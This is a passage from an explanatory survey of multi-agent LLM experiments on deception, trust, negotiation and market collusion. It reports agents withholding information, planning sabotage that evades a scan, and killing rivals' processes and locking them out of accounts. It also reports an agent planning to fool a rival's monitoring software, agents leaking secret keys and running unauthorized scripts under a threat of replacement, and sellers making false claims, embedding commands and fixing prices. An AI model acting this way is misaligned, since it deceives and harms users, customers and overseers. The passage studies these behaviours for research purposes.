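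Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents carried out their plans by withholding information. The larger gap therefore doesn't mean that competitive agents were more honest. Shi and colleagues call this behavior strategic silence, and a classifier that reads messages cannot detect it. In their earlier matrix games (section 7), most broken announcements were already in the private plan. Those games required every agent to announce a move, so an agent could not hide its intentions by keeping quiet.

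Still, silence misleads only if the listener draws a false conclusion from it. A trader doesn't mislead a rival just by not saying where the best supplies are. Experimenters would have to measure what listeners believed before counting a silence as deception.

The risk of being caught can also keep a deceiver quiet. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, several agents build a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolls a die every day. An agent that rolls a 1 has to slip a reference to an egg into the game before the others catch it and vote it out. GPT-5.1 became a saboteur on the first day and planned to write the team's egg-scanning procedure so that it could get an egg past the scan later. AI Digest presents this as an example of the risk of detection paralysing a saboteur. Such an agent may say nothing false even though it intends to deceive.

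*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next turn with what they then did. The two differed 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. The researchers count an agent that threatens an attack and then holds back as a bluffer, though it may have changed its mind.

The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception than either figure alone, because permission to lie should not make agents change their minds more often. Most of the increase came from cases where agents announced one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34%. These figures measure how often agents' actions differed from their announcements, but not whether the real targets had become less cautious.

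### True facts that did not change the vote

A group can also choose badly without anybody saying anything false. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four managers must choose between two job candidates. All of them know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B, and each also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Each manager therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B. Together they know three of A and five of B, but they will find this out only if they tell one another what they know.

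Anthropic's version, introduced in section 6, covered decisions about hiring, investment and buying property. Each model played 400 episodes in groups of four copies, which discussed the choice and then voted. Mythos 5 usually chose well, but groups of the other models gave the better option a majority in at most 36% of episodes. If every member had tossed a coin, the better option would have won a majority, at least three of the four votes, 31% of the time, so most of these discussions produced results close to chance or worse.

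A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence when they had it. The groups' members also wanted the same outcome, so no agent had a reason to lie and full honesty was an equilibrium. Even so, the agents shared too little or made too little use of what they heard. The human senders in section 4, by contrast, revealed more than theory predicts when their interests conflicted.

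Anthropic compares the failure to what happens in human groups, where people either never mention what they alone know or don't press it once a consensus has formed. An instruction to list all private information might be enough if the decisive facts never appear in the conversation, but if they appear and the others disregard them, the listeners have to change. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which happened, but a test could script one member to state every decisive fact and see how the others vote.

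Using copies of one model may make the problem worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same program independently gave a branch of the code the same name. When agents are this alike, three votes for candidate A may amount to little more than one opinion based on the shared facts. A dissenter who treats them as three independent judgements will give in too easily.

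Making agents more trusting would help a lone dissenter, but it would also help a lone liar, such as the false scout in section 6. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. An agent could likewise consider what a speaker stands to gain before deciding how much weight to give the message.

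### Knowing whom to distrust

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn this sort of conditional trust and act on it. Five parties negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, each with four options. They take turns proposing a complete package, and the others vote on it and explain their votes publicly. A package passes if four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. One party secretly wants the talks to fail and has to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining.

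The same parties met for 20 negotiations of up to 15 rounds each. After each one, the honest agents reviewed the transcript and updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. Only the scores carried over to the next negotiation. By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents in groups with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments.

The groups still often failed to reach a deal, although every negotiation had a package that suited all four honest parties, who could have passed it without the saboteur. The table shows how often groups agreed when one or two of the honest parties were hard bargainers. Hard bargainers hold out for more than their minimum. In the rows with the agents' own scores, each agent chose its own criteria for trust.

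| Trust information | Gemini 2.5 Flash: two, one | Grok 4.1 Fast: two, one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0%, 36.5% | 41.5%, 45.5% |
| Own scores | 47.0%, 48.5% | 46.5%, 45.0% |
| Own scores and advice on using them | 47.0%, 52.5% | 53.5%, 68.5% |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5%, 33.5% | 46.5%, 55.5% |

With one hard bargainer in the group, scores alone did not change how often Grok agreed, but scores with advice raised agreement by 23 points over no scores. More accurate scores cannot explain most of that gain, because Grok still agreed 61.5% of the time when the researchers gave advised agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. With two other scoring methods, the same exchange raised agreement by 28 and 30.5 points.

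The advice may have helped even without accurate scores. Grok agreed 10 percentage points more often with random scores and advice than with no scores, though this difference could be due to chance. Accurate scores added another 13 points. Gemini's scores were generally more accurate than Grok's, but Gemini gained less from them, and nothing in groups with two hard bargainers.

Correctly suspecting a saboteur can backfire. The agents' private reasoning shows that some honest agents identified the saboteur, expected it to reject a package, and wrongly concluded that the package would fail whatever they did. They then rejected it too. Because it takes two rejections to block a package, their votes blocked deals that the saboteur could not have stopped alone.

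Some agents held out for more. Without trust scores, hard bargainers in groups of two rejected 72% of acceptable proposals when run on Gemini and 81% when run on Grok. A proposal counted as acceptable if it was at least as good for the voter as no deal. The hard bargainers' prompts told them to demand more than their minimum, so some of the failed negotiations reflect the assigned role rather than a failure to use trust. The choice of models also matters, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement about 95% of the time without trust scores, and Sarker and colleagues concentrated on the two models that had more room to improve.

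The experiment provides more evidence about the saboteur's conduct than about the effect of its words. In one scoring method, agents rated each other on five measures. Four used only proposals and votes, and the fifth checked whether a party's votes matched its stated reasons and priorities. Grok identified the saboteur in more than 95% of assessments using these five measures, so it may hardly have needed the explanations. A version of the game with votes but no explanations would show whether the saboteur's excuses delayed its discovery or persuaded anyone to join it.

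### Explaining a conflict

Talk seems to have worked better when agents were fighting because of a misunderstanding. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They killed one another's processes, locked one another out of accounts and disguised their own work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to send a manipulative message to a rival's monitoring software by making its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the software would leave it alone.

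In other runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised in notes and agreed to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in such a truce, some after one agent had already locked out the rest. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all.

An agent told to use TypeScript would gain nothing by saying "I was told to use Rust," so the statement is credible in much the same way as Susan's announcement about the restaurant in section 3. It also replaces the false belief that the other agent is hostile with one that makes a truce possible. Anthropic did not compare these runs with runs in which the agents could not leave notes, so some of the conflicts might have ended without the notes.

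In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute over programming languages by testing which one gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result. The Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Unlike claims about speed, test results can be checked, but the agents still had to bargain over which test to run.

### Offers of help

An agent can also give away information that its principal wanted it to keep private. Udinmwen (2026) studied cheap AI coding models in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. Agents stuck on a task handed over secret keys when other agents offered to help. Agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed.

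The offer of help is cheap talk, but the key is not, because whoever receives it can use it immediately. An agent that believes a false offer and hands over its key therefore loses more than one that acts on a bad forecast, and it cannot undo the loss by becoming suspicious later.

Agents may reveal more private information in longer conversations. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social platform with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations in multi-turn exchanges than in single-turn ones. A test in which a model is asked for a secret only once may therefore underestimate how much it will reveal to agents it talks to repeatedly.

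## Markets run by AI agents, with real and simulated goods

In the bargaining experiments so far, the goods were mostly invented and a researcher assigned each agent its price limit. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded things people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

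Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences in results between people with Opus and people with Haiku are unlikely to come from the people or their belongings.

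People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees didn't seem to notice, giving deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Some employees had asked for a friendly agent and others for a ruthless one. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because the employees chose their own instructions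 and 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Better words or better prices

Opus may have argued more persuasively than Haiku, but the agents could write messages in all four runs, so the experiment doesn't show what Opus would have earned without messages.

One employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it could spend up to $100 on a bike and called its advertisement a "last hope". The seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Both agents used Opus. In another run, Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38. Under the theory in section 3, sounding so keen should have raised the price the buyer paid, and perhaps it did. But $65 is exactly halfway between $55 and $75, so the agents would have reached the same price if they were simply splitting the difference,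 whatever else they wrote.

Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 that Haiku sold for $35. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down. Their asking prices differed by $20, so most of the $30 gap existed before any haggling.

If Opus had kept its advantage in a run without messages, like those in section 9, the advantage would have come from its prices or its choice of trading partners. Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate how much better they bargained.

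### False claims in business descriptions

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested sellers' claims more directly in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft. A customer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor that meets the customer's needs. It searches the listings, questions the businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

Honest answers seem to have helped. Agents could learn about amenities such as parking by asking, and the leading models did better than a rule that always bought the cheapest matching menu without knowing about the restaurant's amenities.

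The researchers then had some businesses make false claims in their descriptions and compared the results with those from honest descriptions. The customers' agents could not check the claims. One restaurant invented a Michelin listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and another warned of food poisoning at its rivals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it made up awards or popularity. Some descriptions also contained disguised commands, like the disruptive messages in section 9's negotiation contest. These commands often redirected all of the weaker models' payments.

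Unlike Project Deal, this experiment varied what the sellers said, so it shows that their words influenced some buyers. It doesn't show that those buyers were worse off, because the researchers counted payments, and a restaurant with an invented award might still have served the right dish at a fair price.

Many messages arrived too late to influence anyone. In a separate test, every model accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never succeeded. A business that replied slowly would therefore have gained little from describing its food better or more honestly. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may consider later offers more often.

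### When every seller makes the same claim

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let sellers' agents write the descriptions of their own products. The products were 20 real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram, such as an item's price or an account's follower count. The researchers first measured each tool's real quality by running it to find out which of 360 questions per platform it could answer. A buyer's agent then saw one question and the descriptions of ten competing tools, and picked a tool.

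After each round, the sellers' agents could rewrite their descriptions. Their only instruction was to get selected more often. Each had seen a sample of its own tool's output, so it could tell when a claim went beyond the evidence.

Every seller wants buyers to choose its tool, whatever the tool can do. Theory therefore predicts that buyers will learn nothing from the descriptions, just as Rayco learned nothing when every Sally claimed high ability. That did not happen with four of the five seller models. Those sellers added claims, some of them false, but buyers still mostly chose tools that could do the job. The buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level.

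The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came close to the prediction. About half of what its sellers claimed did not appear in the sample output they had seen. They also copied their most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly identical. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random. Buyers chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time, although the researchers shuffled the list for every question. A database of seller contacts could answer none of the questions, but it won customers because it was described as a tool for product data.

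The design made it hard for buyers to protect themselves. They started over with each question and saw neither the tools' names nor their past results, so lying could not damage a seller's reputation. When one added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned, Gemini's sellers exaggerated only mildly. When a sentence instead said that their revenue depended on being selected, they exaggerated more than they did without either sentence.

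### Claims backed by a deposit

A platform can also make false claims expensive. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A good item costs $4 to make and a poor one $2. The platform sets the price at $8 for items advertised as good and $3 for items advertised as poor. A seller therefore earns $4 on a good item sold as good and $6 on a poor item sold as good, in which case the buyer loses $4.

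In one version of the market, buyers could punish a lie only with a bad rating. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit. If the item turned out to be poor, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Averaged over five runs, deceptive sales fell from 46 to 14 with deposits, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers' combined gains nearly doubled.

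Even without deposits, only about 13% of sales were deceptive. A seller could spend its $18 budget each round on nine poor items and earn $54 by calling them good, or on four good ones and earn $16. If all ten sellers had lied every time, they would have earned $5,400 over the ten rounds, since the buyers bought everything on offer. They earned $1,234. Like the models that reported numbers in section 6, the sellers were more honest than their payoffs justified, although some may have been honest to protect their ratings.

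The buyers had more money than they could spend and bought every item in every condition, so it is impossible to tell whether they believed the claims. The claims also weren't quite cheap talk, because advertising an item as good automatically raised its price.

### Sellers who talk to one another

Messages between sellers can help all the sellers involved while harming their customers. When the two firms in section 3 agree to cut output, the price rises from $4 to $6 and the firms earn $4 more between them. Customers' gains, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, fall from $32 to $18, a loss of $14.

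This can happen without either firm lying. Their messages are not manipulative in the sense of section 1, because the listener gains as well as the speaker. An evaluation that checked only whether the agents were honest with each other would not detect the problem.

Anthropic tested private messages between competing agents in a pricing game with three to eight players. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit and had a wholesale cost of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

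Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion. The evidence is clear where the agents agreed on price floors, but matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with equal costs and identical goods will also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, but that price will be close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels, so it is unclear whether the private channel made customers pay more.

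Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared prices with and without messages between sellers. Five GPT-4.1 sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without. In further sessions with messages, they added a threat from the chief executive to decommission sellers with low margins, an overseer that read the sellers' messages, or both. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

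| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and threat | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages, threat and overseer | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. But talking didn't clearly raise their profits. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, while total profit was lower, and the intervals overlap for both measures. Judging by the averages, the sellers sold roughly half as many lots when they could talk, so their higher prices may have lost them many deals. The chief executive's threat raised prices by more than the message channel did.

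Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. However, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers who trade one lot each, everyone could trade at any price in that range. A price above $90 is worse for buyers, but it is therefore not in itself a sign of collusion.

The same feature affects a small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which used this market with a newer model. After 20 rounds, the researchers erased the sellers' memories and chat. The sellers kept to the old price for ten more rounds by reading the public record of trades. The human groups in section 5 also went on colluding after they could no longer talk, but in this market no seller could have gained by undercutting the others.

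### High prices without messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave sellers no way to talk. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, seeing only each other's past prices and their own sales and profits. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 for a monopoly. Profits were 22% above the competitive level.

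The agents could still influence each other through their prices. When one cut its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several rounds. Price signals aren't cheap talk, because a seller that raises its price to get its rival to follow loses sales if the rival doesn't.

The notes each agent wrote to itself between rounds still affected its prices, though no rival read them. Some of these notes warned against starting a price war, and when Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, the agent charged more. An agent with a chat channel can usually reread its own messages too, so part of the apparent effect of talk between sellers may come from sellers reading what they themselves wrote.

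Prices also depend on other features of the software. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that similar agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. Agents charged only 10% more when they differed in patience, and 7% more when some had better data than others.

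Communication doesn't guarantee cooperation, either. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to how alike the agents are. Similarity may make it easy for agents to act together, but it doesn't determine whether they cooperate or defect. Without a version of the game in which the agents couldn't communicate, we can't tell whether communication helped, hurt or had no effect. If the agents had been sellers in a cartel, their defection would have benefited customers.

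### Who is responsible for the agreement

United States antitrust law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on a price floor, but not from independently copying each other's public prices. By this standard, the private channel in Anthropic's pricing game would matter legally even if customers paid the same without it.

In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice criticised companies that don't understand their own pricing technology, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The remark doesn't settle when an exchange between two programs counts as an agreement, but it suggests that a company whose agent negotiated a price floor could not expect to escape blame by pointing to the software.

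A company cannot find out how its agent will behave just by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, although GPT-4 agents in their experiment had already reached collusive prices.
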